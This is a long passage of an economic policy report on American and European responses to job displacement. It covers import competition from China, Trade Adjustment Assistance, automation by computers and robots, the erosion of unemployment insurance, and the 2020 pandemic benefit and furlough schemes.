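Comparing commuting zones shows how much worse those more exposed to import competition did than others. It cannot show how many jobs the country lost, because it misses anything that affected every zone equally, such as lower prices for imported goods. Estimates of the national total need extra assumptions and vary widely.

Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, whose results appear in the 2016 review, produced one of the lower estimates. They calculated that manufacturing would have lost 560,000 fewer jobs by 2011 if Chinese imports had stopped gaining market share in 1999. This figure covers only industries that competed directly with Chinese goods, not their suppliers, such as the sawmills and screw makers that sold to furniture factories.

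In the 2025 essay, Autor and colleagues estimate that Chinese import competition eliminated 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, which they describe as about a quarter of the total decline. These figures are inconsistent. Payroll counts show that factories lost about 3.4 million jobs in those years, so a quarter would be about 850,000, and 1.5 to 2 million would be roughly half. Half is closer to the estimate in the 2021 paper, which attributes 55% of the fall in the share of people with factory jobs to China. "Up to 2 million" is therefore best read as the top of the range.

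Several critics think gains elsewhere offset much of the loss. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that zones facing more import competition gained more jobs outside manufacturing. They also found that 40% of the shift from factory to other work happened inside the same firms, which closed production lines in some places and hired designers, managers and marketing staff in others. Autor and colleagues could not find the extra local jobs in 2021. They did find them in their 2025 data, mostly after 2010, but few displaced workers had moved into them.

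Exports may also have offset some of the job losses. Robert Feenstra and colleagues found that growth in total American exports was associated with more manufacturing jobs, although growth in exports to China made no difference. In Germany, according to Autor and colleagues, the jobs gained from selling cars and machine tools to China roughly made up for those lost to Chinese imports.

Some critics also argue that the factory jobs would have disappeared anyway because of robots or imports from other low-wage countries. Autor and colleagues reply that technological change did not suddenly speed up after 2001, so it can't explain the timing of the losses. Even if employment would have fallen to the same level anyway, a slower decline would have let more workers retire before their jobs disappeared.

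Most economists think the country as a whole gained from the trade because consumers paid less for many goods, and models of the whole economy usually find a small overall gain. But Autor and colleagues calculate that average income fell in a substantial number of commuting zones, even after allowing for lower prices. The overall gain was probably large enough to compensate the people who lost, but most of them did not receive that compensation.

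### The programmes that paid

Government payments rose in exposed zones, but by much less than wages fell. Autor and colleagues report that for each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker between 1990 and 2007, annual wage income fell by $549 per adult and government payments rose by $58 per person. The second figure is averaged over children as well as adults, so the two are not exactly comparable, but payments clearly replaced less than a fifth of the lost wages.

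Retirement, disability and medical benefits made up most of the increase. In the years to 2019, the largest rises were in Social Security, which pays pensions and disability benefits, and Medicare, the federal health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. Spending on programmes for poor households hardly changed.

Social Security and Medicare worked as automatic stabilisers, but people can normally claim from them only if they are old enough or a doctor has certified that they cannot work. They gave older and disabled workers an income after they left the labour force, but did not help a 40-year-old furniture maker find a new job, which was what TAA was meant to do.

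### Seven years to the first approval

The idea of compensating workers harmed by imports came from the steelworkers' union. Its president, David McDonald, proposed it in 1954 to a presidential commission on trade, which rejected it by 16 votes to 1. John F. Kennedy introduced a similar bill as a senator. As president, he included Trade Adjustment Assistance in the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, partly to win union support for lower tariffs, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026).

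The law offered generous benefits. Together with unemployment insurance, a worker could get up to 75% of their previous wage for a year, and for another 26 weeks if they were in training. But unlike with unemployment insurance, a federal body had to decide that imports had caused the layoffs before anyone could claim TAA. Workers, usually through their union, filed a petition on behalf of everyone who had lost their job at a plant.

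In the first six-plus years of Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers and firms filed 26 petitions, and the government approved none. The law required that imports resulting from a trade agreement be the major cause of the job loss, which was very hard to prove. Congress had tightened this wording during negotiations, and the Tariff Commission, which judged the petitions, interpreted it even more strictly. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations did little to change this. The first approvals came in November 1969, seven years after the law passed.

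The Trade Act of 1974 loosened the eligibility test and gave officials 60 days to decide each petition. The government certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, including almost 700,000 in 1980. Certified workers could apply for help but did not necessarily receive it.

President Reagan then proposed cuts to TAA, which Congress passed in 1981. Officials also became much stricter, and the share of applications they approved fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982. Their stricter attitude had almost as much effect as the change in the law. The number of applications also collapsed, possibly because many workers thought the programme no longer existed.

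Congress extended the programme in 1993 to people whose plants had moved to Mexico or Canada, and in 2002 to people who made parts for products that competed with imports. Service workers did not become eligible until 2009, 47 years after the original act. Their exclusion was a case of policy drift, in which a programme weakens because its rules stay the same while the economy changes. In 1962 few service jobs faced foreign competition, but by the 2000s companies were moving call centres and software work abroad.

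The 2009 law also allowed up to two and a half years of payments for people in training. About 280,000 workers were certified in the 2010 fiscal year, the most since 1980. By then Chinese imports had almost stopped gaining market share, so the most generous version of TAA came after most of the damage.

Communities got even less help than workers. A fund for areas hurt by the North American trade agreement took more than three years to write its guidelines and start making payments, and it received under $45 million in total. Congress stopped renewing TAA in 2022, and the program has since served only workers who already had approval.

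### Whom it reached

From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training, according to Leibenluft. Import competition from China eliminated up to 2 million jobs over about seven years. At those rates, TAA would have covered about 910,000 workers over seven years, or 46% of the highest estimate of jobs lost. Fewer than 350,000, or less than 18%, would have started training.

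These percentages overstate TAA's reach. The program covered workers displaced by imports from every country, so only some of the 130,000 had lost their jobs because of China, and many of those covered never claimed benefits. The 2 million is a net figure, so more people than that probably lost a job at some point. If the true number of jobs lost was nearer the lower estimates, TAA covered a larger share of displaced workers, but the two problems with the 130,000 figure would remain.

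Those who received help often waited months or years after their layoff. Unions had been calling the programme "burial insurance" since the 1970s, though several studies credit it with slightly softening the political backlash against trade. Workers who lost their jobs to new machines got nothing from the programme, even if they worked in the same factory as people who lost theirs to imports. Leibenluft argues that officials focused so much on excluding ineligible workers that they failed to reach eligible ones.

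The European Union's European Globalisation Adjustment Fund began work in 2007. It helps national governments pay for training and job searches after large layoffs, originally those of at least 1,000 workers. Governments must apply for each case, and the European Parliament and the member states must approve the money. The fund has helped roughly 10,000 workers a year, far fewer than TAA. Most displaced Europeans depend on their own country's unemployment benefits and training schemes, so the fund's small size matters less than TAA's did.

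### Did it help those it reached?

For decades, evaluators thought TAA did little good. The research firm Mathematica surveyed workers who had received TAA in 1976 and concluded that the programme's services barely reduced their losses. Mathematica's best-known study of TAA, which the Labor Department commissioned and published in 2012, compared participants with unemployed workers who had not taken part. Leibenluft summarises the results of this and later studies.

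After four years, participants had almost caught up with the other workers in employment and earnings, and by some measures were slightly ahead. But they had spent much of that time in training without a wage, so their total income was lower even after counting TAA payments. Including the cost to the government, Mathematica estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant.

The economist Benjamin Hyman reached the opposite conclusion in 2018, finding that TAA raised workers' earnings. The Labor Department assigned each petition to an investigator, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others, even within the same industry. Similar groups of workers could therefore get different decisions. Hyman used these differences and 20 years of census data to estimate TAA's effect on workers. Those who received it and retrained earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although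 they gave up about $10,000 while training. They were also more likely to change industry and move to a place with better jobs.

The studies' findings differ partly because they cover different lengths of time. Training lowers workers' income at first and raises it later, so a four-year study counts nearly all of the lost income and only part of the gains. The participants in Mathematica's study also finished their courses during or just after the worst recession since the 1930s.

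Estimates of TAA's effect also depend on the comparison group. People who sign up for long retraining may have worse prospects than other unemployed people, for example because their whole industry is disappearing. If the data do not record this difference, a study will wrongly attribute to TAA losses that the workers would have suffered anyway. Mathematica's researchers acknowledged this problem. Hyman's method largely avoids it, as long as investigators received cases roughly at random.

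However, Hyman's estimate applies to borderline petitions, those that a strict investigator would reject and a lenient one would approve. Workers with an obvious claim might have benefited more or less. The gains also faded over time in states where training courses were short. The later study is better evidence that TAA could raise earnings, but it does not show that every version of the programme was worth its cost.

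The evidence for wage insurance is more straightforward. Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the gap between their old wage and a lower new one. TAA offered it to workers over 50, up to $10,000 in total. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared displaced workers just above and just below the age cutoff, who were otherwise very similar. Eligible workers were 8% to 17% more likely to have a job during the first two years, and they earned about $18,000 more over four years. The effect on employment then faded to zero.

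The researchers estimate that wage insurance more than paid for itself, since people who worked more also paid more tax and claimed fewer benefits. Unlike a training allowance, it pays only people who have found a job, so it encourages a quick return to work rather than delaying it. The result may not hold for much younger workers, who have more years to benefit from retraining. Congress let wage insurance lapse in 2022 along with the rest of TAA.

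## Computers and industrial robots, 1980–2020

Trade Adjustment Assistance was meant for people who lost work to imports. Congress never created a similar programme for people who lost work to computers or robots, although the office and factory jobs that computers could do declined for decades. Displaced clerks and machine operators had to rely on general programmes, mainly unemployment insurance, which reached a shrinking share of the unemployed.

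### Why computers replaced routine work

Computers follow written instructions, so an employer could hand a task to a computer only if somebody could write down every step. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane called such tasks routine, and used the idea to explain which jobs computers were replacing. Calculating a payroll, retyping a corrected letter and making the same cut in a thousand metal plates are routine. Routine work can still take skill, and a good bookkeeper took years to train. Cleaning a hotel room needs less schooling, but nobody could write down every step, because guests leave rooms in different states.

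As computing became cheaper, employers needed fewer people in routine jobs such as clerk and machine operator, many of which paid middling wages. Demand grew for managers and engineers, whose work computers made more productive, and for cleaners and carers, whose work computers could not do. Economists call this job polarisation.

The total number of routine jobs was still growing in the 1980s. The table shows later changes. Its data come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers, except for the last row, which is approximate and comes from the bureau's occupational projections.

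| American occupations | Period | Start | End | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 2000–07 | 12.40 million | 10.15 million | −2.8% |
| | 2007–10 | 10.15 million | 8.24 million | −6.7% |
| | 2010–18 | 8.24 million | 9.12 million | +1.3% |
| Office and administrative support | 2000–07 | 22.94 million | 23.27 million | +0.2% |
| | 2007–10 | 23.27 million | 21.50 million | −2.6% |
| | 2010–18 | 21.50 million | 21.83 million | +0.2% |
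| Word processors and typists | 2002–18 | about 240,000 | about 60,000 | −8.3% |

Over the whole period, production jobs fell by 1.7% a year and office jobs by only 0.3%. Office jobs fell slowly partly because the category includes growing occupations such as customer service representatives. The number of typists fell almost as fast as the number of English handloom weavers had between 1831 and 1850, but few typists were left by 2002, and a typist could often move to another office job in the same building. The fall in production jobs also includes those lost to Chinese imports.

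### Did the jobs go in recessions?

Both large groups lost jobs most heavily around the recession of 2007–09 and had not regained all of them nine years after it ended. In work first circulated in 2012, the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu calculated that nearly all of the net loss of routine jobs since the mid-1980s happened within a year of a recession. Before the mid-1980s, employers laid off routine workers in recessions and hired again afterwards, but they did not hire again after the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09.

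Jaimovich and Siu used this to explain "jobless recoveries", in which output grows again but employment barely does. Before 1990, total American employment grew by a little over 5% in the two years after a recession's low point. Since then, it has grown by just under 1%. *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries in the US* supports their account with quarterly data for 1976–2013. It identifies a break around 1990 in how routine and non-routine employment moved over the business cycle, and estimates that employment recoveries would have been significantly stronger without it.

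If computers caused jobless recoveries, other rich countries should have had them too, because they bought the same computers. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, tested this with 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. After 1985, output recovered more slowly than before, but employment did not recover significantly more slowly. Neither industries with more routine work nor industries whose tasks robots could do fared worse than others in these later recoveries. The American data on their own did fit Jaimovich and Siu's account.

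Graetz and Michaels used yearly data on industries rather than occupations, so they could have missed some changes within industries. They also found some sign that industries using more computers hired more slowly in the first year of recent recoveries. Still, their evidence is good reason to think that technology alone does not produce jobless recoveries. Something particular to the United States must have contributed, and they mention the decline of unions and longer unemployment benefits as possibilities other economists have raised.

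*The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2014) measured how often people moved into and out of routine work. The decline in routine jobs was concentrated in recessions, but according to a VoxEU column on this research, it happened mainly because fewer people entered those jobs. Changes in the rate at which workers quit or lost them explain very little of the decline. Unemployed people became less likely to find a routine job, particularly if they had held one before, and changes in the behaviour of the young mattered most.

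Recessions have always brought layoffs, but from the 1990s a laid-off clerk or machinist was much less likely to return to the same kind of work. This made displacement hard to recognise. In 2009 a bookkeeper whose job had gone for good filed the same unemployment claim as a builder waiting for the housing market to recover.

It is uncertain how much of the loss of routine jobs computers caused. *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, by Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, models a labour market in which people choose an occupation or choose not to work. In the model, automation alone accounted for a relatively small part of the fall in routine employment and of the accompanying rise in low-wage service work and in people without jobs. This result depends on how the model represents automation, but it suggests that not every routine job that disappeared was lost to automation.

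### Robots in American factories

Robots are easier to study than computers because an international trade body counts them by industry. It defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable machine that can do several tasks, such as welding, painting and packing, without an operator, which excludes cranes and conveyor belts. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, or 120,000 robots. Car makers used 38% of the robots in the United States and western Europe.

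Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared American commuting zones much as Autor and colleagues did for Chinese imports. Exposure depended on each zone's mix of industries, and the instrument was the growth of robots in the same industries in Europe, where adoption was further ahead. Zones that later became exposed had followed a similar path to other zones between 1970 and 1990. The results held after controlling for imports from China and the decline of routine jobs, though, as in the import studies, a shock common to Europe and America could distort them.

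Each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs in a zone by 0.39 percentage points, compared with a zone without robots, and lowered hourly wages by about 0.77%. Each robot eliminated about six jobs, many of them outside the factories, in construction, shops and personal services, because local people had less to spend.

The national effect should be smaller, because robots make goods cheaper for everyone. To estimate it, Acemoglu and Restrepo had to assume, among other things, that a robot does the work of three people and cuts costs by 30%. They estimated a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs in total. This figure is less certain than the local estimate, though it changed little when they varied the assumptions.

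The 400,000 jobs lost to robots from 1993 to 2007 average under 30,000 a year, in a country with more than 130 million payroll jobs. Soft-coal mines alone lost 47,000 jobs a year between 1950 and 1954. Estimated by the same method, the local damage from Chinese imports was about two and a half times that from robots.

### Robots in Germany

Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar method to 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014. It used robot adoption in seven other European countries to isolate the effect of the technology, and social security records to follow individual workers from job to job.

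Each robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs. Service employers, mainly firms selling to other businesses, added enough jobs to offset the loss, so total employment hardly changed. The service gains came mostly from places where car makers installed robots. The factory losses and the service gains could each be zero under the more cautious of two ways of calculating the margin of error, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

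The figures imply that Germany gained more than 110,000 robots and lost roughly 190,000 of its initial 6.6 million factory jobs to them. The loss to robots averaged about 0.15% a year, and retirements could have absorbed a loss many times larger. Total German manufacturing employment fell by about 0.9% a year.

The workers already in the factories mostly stayed. People in places with more robots were more likely to be at their original plant twenty years later, though less likely to have moved to another factory. Existing manufacturing workers accounted for about a sixth of the fall in factory jobs. Just over half of the fall came from fewer people taking factory jobs among those who entered the labour market after 1994, and most of the rest came from fewer people moving into manufacturing from other industries or from being out of work.

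Dauth and colleagues also followed 720,000 factory workers aged 22 to 44 in 1994. They compared a worker in an industry at the 75th percentile of robot adoption with one in an industry at the 25th. Over twenty years, the more exposed worker spent 171 more days at the original plant and earned more there. About three-quarters of those extra earnings came from a different occupation, usually one with less routine work. The more exposed worker's total earnings over the period were lower by about 9% of one year's pay, but the difference was not statistically significant.

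Workers who stayed with their employer gained, while those who had to leave earned less and did not easily recover. Machine operators, whose tasks robots took over most directly, lost a total of about 41% of a year's pay over the two decades in the same comparison.

People entering the labor market found fewer factory jobs open to them and took service jobs instead. More of them went to university and fewer took apprenticeships, so Dauth and colleagues think some may have ended up better off. The researchers don't have the lifetime earnings data needed to know whether they did.

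### What German institutions contributed

German law makes dismissals slow and costly for all but the smallest employers. In most large plants the workers elect a works council, which employers must consult about reorganisations and which can negotiate compensation when jobs are cut. Councils and unions can also accept lower pay or flexible hours in exchange for a promise to avoid layoffs. Because dismissals are expensive, employers have a reason to retrain workers, for example by teaching welders to maintain robots.

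Dauth and colleagues split the districts by the share of workers who belonged to a union in 1993. Workers' tendency to stay at their plant was twice as strong in the more unionized districts, and the estimated loss of factory jobs was about a third as large. Entrants also lost fewer factory openings there, so job security for incumbents did not leave entrants worse off.

Districts with strong unions may have differed in other ways, such as in the kinds of firms they had, so this comparison does not prove that unions were the cause. The estimates for the two groups also overlap. Institutions convincingly explain why German employers moved people to new tasks instead of dismissing them, since high dismissal costs would encourage this. They explain less convincingly why Germany's total employment held up. German car makers were selling to a growing world market, and robots helped them sell more.

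### Training and notice in the United States

The American laws that helped displaced workers in these years covered job loss from any cause. The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 replaced the programmes that had grown out of the 1962 retraining act and set aside money for displaced workers. Unlike Trade Adjustment Assistance, it did not require proof of why a job was lost. But its budget was small, and it paid little towards living costs. Government analysts in the mid-1980s estimated that it served well under a tenth of eligible workers. In a Texas experiment at about that time, help with job searches got displaced workers back to work sooner, and adding classroom courses made little further difference.

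Congress took longer to require notice of layoffs. Members had been proposing bills since the 1970s, and the House narrowly rejected one in 1985. In 1988 President Reagan vetoed a trade bill that contained a notice requirement. Congress then passed the requirement separately, and Reagan let it become law without signing it. Under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, which took effect in February 1989, private employers with at least 100 workers must give 60 days' warning of a plant closure or mass layoff. The law generally applies when at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs. A layoff without a closure must also affect at least a third of the site's workers or at least 500 people.

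The WARN Act's sixty days' notice gives people time to look for work while they are still being paid, at almost no cost to the government. However, no agency enforces the Act, so workers have to sue. Congress's audit office found that the law covered only about a quarter of the mass layoffs and closures in 2001, and that employers gave notice in about a third of those, or fewer than one in ten overall. The law also did not cover gradual cuts, such as an insurance company replacing clerks with software by eliminating fifteen posts a year.

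### Disability insurance filled some of the gap

Social Security Disability Insurance pays a monthly benefit, usually until retirement age, to people whose health prevents them from doing substantial work. In 1984 Congress loosened the medical test, giving more weight to pain and mental illness. The number of disabled workers on the programme rose from about 2.7 million in 1985 to about 8.9 million in 2014, then fell slightly.

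Much of the growth in disability insurance, by some estimates more than half, came from an ageing population and from more women having the work record to qualify. But applications also rose when and where jobs disappeared, especially among people with little schooling. Someone with a bad back might manage a desk job or run a familiar machine, and apply for disability insurance only after losing that job.

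This support was a poor substitute for help with displacement. Payments cannot start until five full months after the disability begins, and an applicant who had to appeal could wait more than a year. Working while waiting weakened the claim. Very few recipients returned to work.

### How unemployment insurance weakened

Unemployment insurance was already law and should have been the main support. In the 1950s about half of unemployed Americans received regular state benefits. The share fell to about a third in the 1980s and to about 28% in 2019. That year it was roughly one in ten in North Carolina and more than half in New Jersey.

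Some of the fall came from changes in who was unemployed. People moved to southern states with stricter rules, and unions, which had told members how to claim, weakened. Many people also had too little recent work to qualify or had been unemployed so long that their benefits had run out. States tightened their rules, and in 1979 the federal government began taxing benefits, which made them less worth claiming.

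The financing of unemployment insurance is a clear case of policy drift. The federal unemployment tax applies only to the first part of each worker's pay, called the taxable wage base, and states must tax at least that much. Congress set the base at $3,000 in 1939, more than twice average annual pay. It raised the base to $7,000, effective in 1983, and then left it there. That was about 40% of average pay in 1983 and about 12% in 2019. Just to keep up with prices, the base would have had to reach about $18,000 by 2019. Some states taxed more of each worker's pay, but others, including California and Florida, stayed at the minimum.

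Many states therefore entered the recession of 2007–09 with too little in reserve for unemployment benefits. More than thirty borrowed from the federal government to keep paying them, and federal law automatically raises employers' taxes in states that are slow to repay. Several legislatures cut benefits. Almost every state had offered up to 26 weeks for about half a century, but some began to shorten this in 2011. By 2019 nine states offered less, and Florida and North Carolina offered only 12 weeks when unemployment was low.

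These cuts were deliberate, but they came about because Congress had left one number unchanged for decades. They also came at a bad time for workers in routine jobs, because twelve weeks is very little time to find a new occupation.

### Did the slow pace excuse the absence of policy?

There is a reasonable case that workers displaced by computers and robots did not need a special programme. Production jobs fell by 1.7% a year and office jobs by 0.3%, while far more people than that leave their occupation in an ordinary year. Robots removed jobs more slowly still. A programme would also have required officials to decide whether someone had lost their job because of a computer, and the history of Trade Adjustment Assistance suggests they could have done this very badly.

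Production jobs fell faster than the yearly average during the recession, by 6.7% a year between 2007 and 2010. If attrition was 4% a year, as in the earlier invented example, employers laid off about 770,000 of the 1.9 million workers who held the lost jobs. The true number was probably higher, because fewer people quit in a recession. Layoffs did lasting harm to workers with long service. In a well-known study of Pennsylvania in the 1980s, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that such workers were still earning about 25% less around six years after a mass layoff.

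Gradual decline also affected workers unequally. Edin and colleagues found that earnings losses in Sweden were heaviest among the lowest earners in each occupation. These losses came from lower pay, fewer years in work and more time in unemployment and retraining. In the United States, the fall in routine employment was concentrated mainly among young and middle-aged men with little schooling and women with a moderate amount. Cortes and colleagues found that the same groups accounted for much of the growth in low-wage service work and in the number of people without jobs.

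Better-funded unemployment insurance, with longer benefits in bad years, would have helped the people laid off around 2009 without anyone having to establish whether a computer, a robot or a Chinese factory was responsible. It would not have helped a young man who left school in 2010 and never got the factory job his father had. He needed affordable training or an employer who was hiring.

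## The emergency programmes of 2020

When the COVID-19 pandemic shut down much of the American economy in March 2020, Congress raised unemployment benefits and opened them to the self-employed within two weeks. The pandemic differed from an automation wave because a virus had closed the workplaces and most of the jobs came back. But the response shows that governments can act quickly when job loss is sudden, visible and nobody's fault. Even then, money can be slow to reach people, especially through an unemployment insurance system that had been weakening for decades.

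### Five days to notice, eight to legislate

Over the previous year, Americans had filed between 201,000 and 237,000 new claims for unemployment insurance each week. The next table shows the claims that followed, from the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020).

| Week ending | New claims | In Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | 211,000 | |
| 14 March | 282,000 | |
| 21 March | 3,307,000 | Senate leaders introduce the first version of the CARES Act (19 March) |
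| 28 March | 6,867,000 | The CARES Act becomes law (27 March) |
| 4 April | 6,606,000 | |

Workers filed 16.8 million claims in the last three weeks, equal to nearly 12% of the jobs that unemployment insurance covered, though some people applied more than once. American coal mines took about ten months to lose that share of their jobs in the early 1950s.

The CARES Act added $600 to every recipient's weekly unemployment benefit until the end of July. It also created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a temporary scheme for self-employed people, gig workers and others whom the regular system excluded. People who had used up their regular benefits got 13 more weeks, which Congress later extended to 53.

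Counting from 14 March, the end of the first week in which claims clearly rose, the recognition lag was about five days and the enactment lag was another eight. Congress did not wait for statistics; the Labor Department published the first record count on 26 March, one day before the act became law.

Delivery took much longer. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's audit *COVID-19* (2021) measured the days from the act to each state's first payment. The average was 25 days for the $600 supplement, 38 for the self-employed scheme and 50 for the extra weeks of benefits, and individual states took from 3 to 111 days. Delivery therefore made up between two-thirds and four-fifths of the total policy lag, even though these figures count only the days until a state first paid anyone.

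### Why everyone got the same $600

Regular benefits replaced about half of a typical worker's old wage. To restore everyone's full wage, the states would have had to calculate a different supplement for each person. Their computer systems could not do this, according to *Lessons Learned from Expanded Unemployment Insurance during COVID-19* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2022). Congress instead chose a flat sum, based largely on the average earnings of people who were unemployed before the pandemic.

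With the $600 weekly supplement, the median claimant received 145% of their old wage, and claimants in the lowest-paid fifth typically received more than 200%. This gave the most help to the people with the least savings. But a laid-off shop assistant could receive more than a colleague who kept working and risked infection.

### Waiting for the first payment

The Labor Department expects states to pay 87% of new claimants within two or three weeks. In January 2020, about 7% of people receiving a first payment had waited more than three weeks, according to NBC Chicago. That summer about half had, and in June 2021 the figure was still 38%.

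Nearly half of Ohio's first unemployment payments took more than 70 days, according to the federal Pandemic Response Accountability Committee. *Federal data sheds light on Oregon unemployment delays* (Davidson, 2020) reported that most people in Oregon who got their first regular payment in August had waited more than ten weeks. Their waits were longer than typical because the state had already paid the simpler claims. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2022) estimated that at least 6.2 million people nationwide waited a month or more.

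The waits harmed workers. Ganong and colleagues cite research showing that workers whose benefits came a month late cut their spending by 10 percentage points more than those who waited less than a month. Stateline's *Unemployment Payments Weeks Late in Nearly Every State* (2020) describes a woman in South Dakota who applied in early May, used up her savings and borrowed from her family. She found a job in August, before the state had decided her claim.

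Part of the explanation is how the federal government pays for administration. Its grants to states depend partly on the number of claims, so they shrink when unemployment is low. They fell by 21% between 2010 and 2019, from $3.2 billion to $2.5 billion, according to *Unemployment Insurance*, a 2022 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. States cut staff in those years. In the six states GAO studied, new claims in March to May 2020 were 10 to 25 times their level a year earlier.

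Old computer systems also contributed to the delays, though they were probably not the main cause. States that had finished modernising their systems started paying the extra weeks of benefits 15 days sooner, on average, than states still planning to modernise. They started the self-employed scheme 8 days sooner, but did not start paying the $600 any sooner.

The self-employed scheme was the slowest to reach claimants because states had to build it from scratch, and many required people to apply for regular benefits and be turned down first. A typical first payment in 2019 covered about two weeks of benefits, but under the new scheme it covered six or seven because people had waited longer.

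Delays returned when Congress renewed the programmes at the end of December 2020, just as they were expiring. A month later, nearly a quarter of states had not resumed federal payments, according to The Century Foundation's *Tardy Stimulus Action Causes Pandemic Unemployment Benefit Delays*. Economists have since proposed automatic triggers that would avoid such gaps.

### Fraud

States were under pressure to pay quickly and dropped many of their usual checks. At first, applicants to the self-employed scheme only had to declare that they were eligible. The inspector general's 2022 audit examined 214 claims in California, Georgia, Kentucky and Michigan and estimated that those states had improperly paid 42% of the money they distributed under the new scheme and the $600 supplement. About 14% of the total went to likely fraudsters. Some of the other improper payments went to people who had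 not supplied the right documents but may have been eligible.

The four states were among the riskiest, so the national rate was probably lower. GAO estimated that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. The Labor Department objected that GAO's model probably overestimated the fraud, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). By May 2023 states had recovered $1.2 billion of the fraudulent payments.

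### What the American programmes did

Despite these problems, American unemployment insurance reached more people in 2020 than ever before. States paid $572 billion to 31 million workers. The ratio of people on regular benefits to people out of work rose from 28% in 2019 to 78%, then fell back to 37% in 2021. Spending by jobless households rose by more than 20% when the $600 arrived, while people with jobs were spending less. Expanded benefits lowered the official poverty rate in 2020 by 1.4 percentage points, and by 2.5 points among Black households.

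Many politicians feared that such generous benefits would keep people from working. Ganong and colleagues estimate that without the $600 supplement, about 840,000 more people would have had jobs in July 2020, when employment was 13 million below its February level. More than half of recipients went back to work before the supplement expired, most of them to jobs that paid less than their benefits.

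In the summer of 2021, 26 states ended the federal benefits early. Over the next eight weeks, jobless workers there lost an average of $1,385 in benefits and earned only $93 more.

These small effects on employment may not recur in other circumstances. About 70% of the people who left unemployment benefits in the second quarter of 2020 returned to their old employer, compared with 20% in normal times. Someone waiting to be called back has little reason to look for another job, whatever the benefit pays. Ganong and colleagues think the most plausible explanations for the small effects are specific to the pandemic, including these recalls, closed schools and fear of infection.

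### Germany and Britain kept people on the payroll

Germany relied mainly on its existing short-time work scheme, in which firms cut hours to avoid layoffs and the state replaces part of the lost wages. A firm normally qualifies only if at least a third of its employees lose 10% or more of their hours. The government lowered this threshold to a tenth of employees and raised the maximum duration in stages from 12 months to 28.

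Under Germany's short-time work scheme, the state normally replaces 60% of lost take-home pay, or 67% for parents. Employers pay the money along with wages and then claim it back, so workers do not have to apply to an agency. At the peak, about one in six German employees was on short-time work, according to *Short-Time Work Extensions* (Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues, 2025). The scheme cost about €22 billion in 2020.

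Britain had no comparable scheme and built one in a month. On 20 March 2020, three days before the first lockdown, the government announced that it would pay 80% of the wages of furloughed employees (those on temporary leave), up to £2,500 a month. Employers could apply from 20 April. The tax authority, HMRC, already received details of employees' pay every payday and used them to determine which jobs qualified.

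The British scheme took slightly longer to open than the average American state took to start paying the $600, but 99% of the payments it made by October 2020 arrived within six working days of the claim. Employers had known since 20 March that the money was coming, which gave them a reason not to dismiss people in the meantime.

The scheme supported 11.7 million jobs and cost £70 billion. HM Treasury and HMRC's *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation* (2023) estimates that it saved about 4 million jobs, at £17,500 each, and puts the net benefit to society at £50 billion. These estimates depend on how many employers would have kept their staff without help, which nobody can observe. The two departments were also judging their own scheme, although outside economists reviewed the work.

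About 5% of the furlough money went to error and fraud. Britain's scheme for the self-employed was harder to target, because their incomes do not pass through an employer's payroll. The National Audit Office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that 18% of the scheme's first three rounds of grants, or £3.5 billion, went to people whose turnover had risen.

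### Does short-time work save jobs or delay moves?

Critics of short-time work argue that it can hold people in jobs that will not return while other firms are trying to hire. In *The Employment and Output Effects of Short-Time Work in Germany*, Cooper, Meyer and Schott modelled Germany's use of short-time work in 2009–10. They found that it can prevent unemployment from rising in a recession but also makes vacancies harder to fill, which reduces output.

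Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether paying for longer saves more jobs. In December 2012 the German government unexpectedly raised the maximum duration of support from six months to twelve, but only for firms that had joined the scheme after June 2012. A year later, workers at these firms were about as likely to be out of work as workers at firms that had joined just before the cutoff. The difference was 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±2 points.

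However, pay rose by up to 5.9 percentage points more over four years in the firms with longer support. The other firms had apparently kept their staff by holding down wages, so much of the extra subsidy went to higher wages. When a firm's support ended, more workers left, but nearly all of them went straight to other jobs, even in places with high unemployment.

This is good evidence against very long short-time work in Germany, but not against having a scheme at all, because even the firms that got less support got six months of it. German employers and workers can also adjust pay more easily than those in countries such as Italy, where longer support might save more jobs. The British government gradually made employers pay more of the cost of its furlough scheme and closed it after about a year and a half. The scheme was still supporting 1.14 million jobs at the end, but closing it had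 very little effect on unemployment.

### What automation would change

Governments expected the pandemic to end, so it made sense to pay people to wait for their old jobs, but a clerk replaced by software has no job to wait for. German short-time work rules require the cut in hours to be temporary, which would exclude an insurer that had permanently moved its claims handling to software. An emergency programme for permanent job losses would also have no obvious end date, whereas Congress could write one into each of its pandemic laws.

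The pandemic also hit almost every place and industry at once, so nobody could miss it. By contrast, the earlier invented example, with a 10% yearly decline, has 60,000 layoffs in its first year, or about 1,150 a week. Those layoffs would not show up in the national count of new unemployment claims, which rose by 31,000 from one week to the next in late 2019, an ordinary period.

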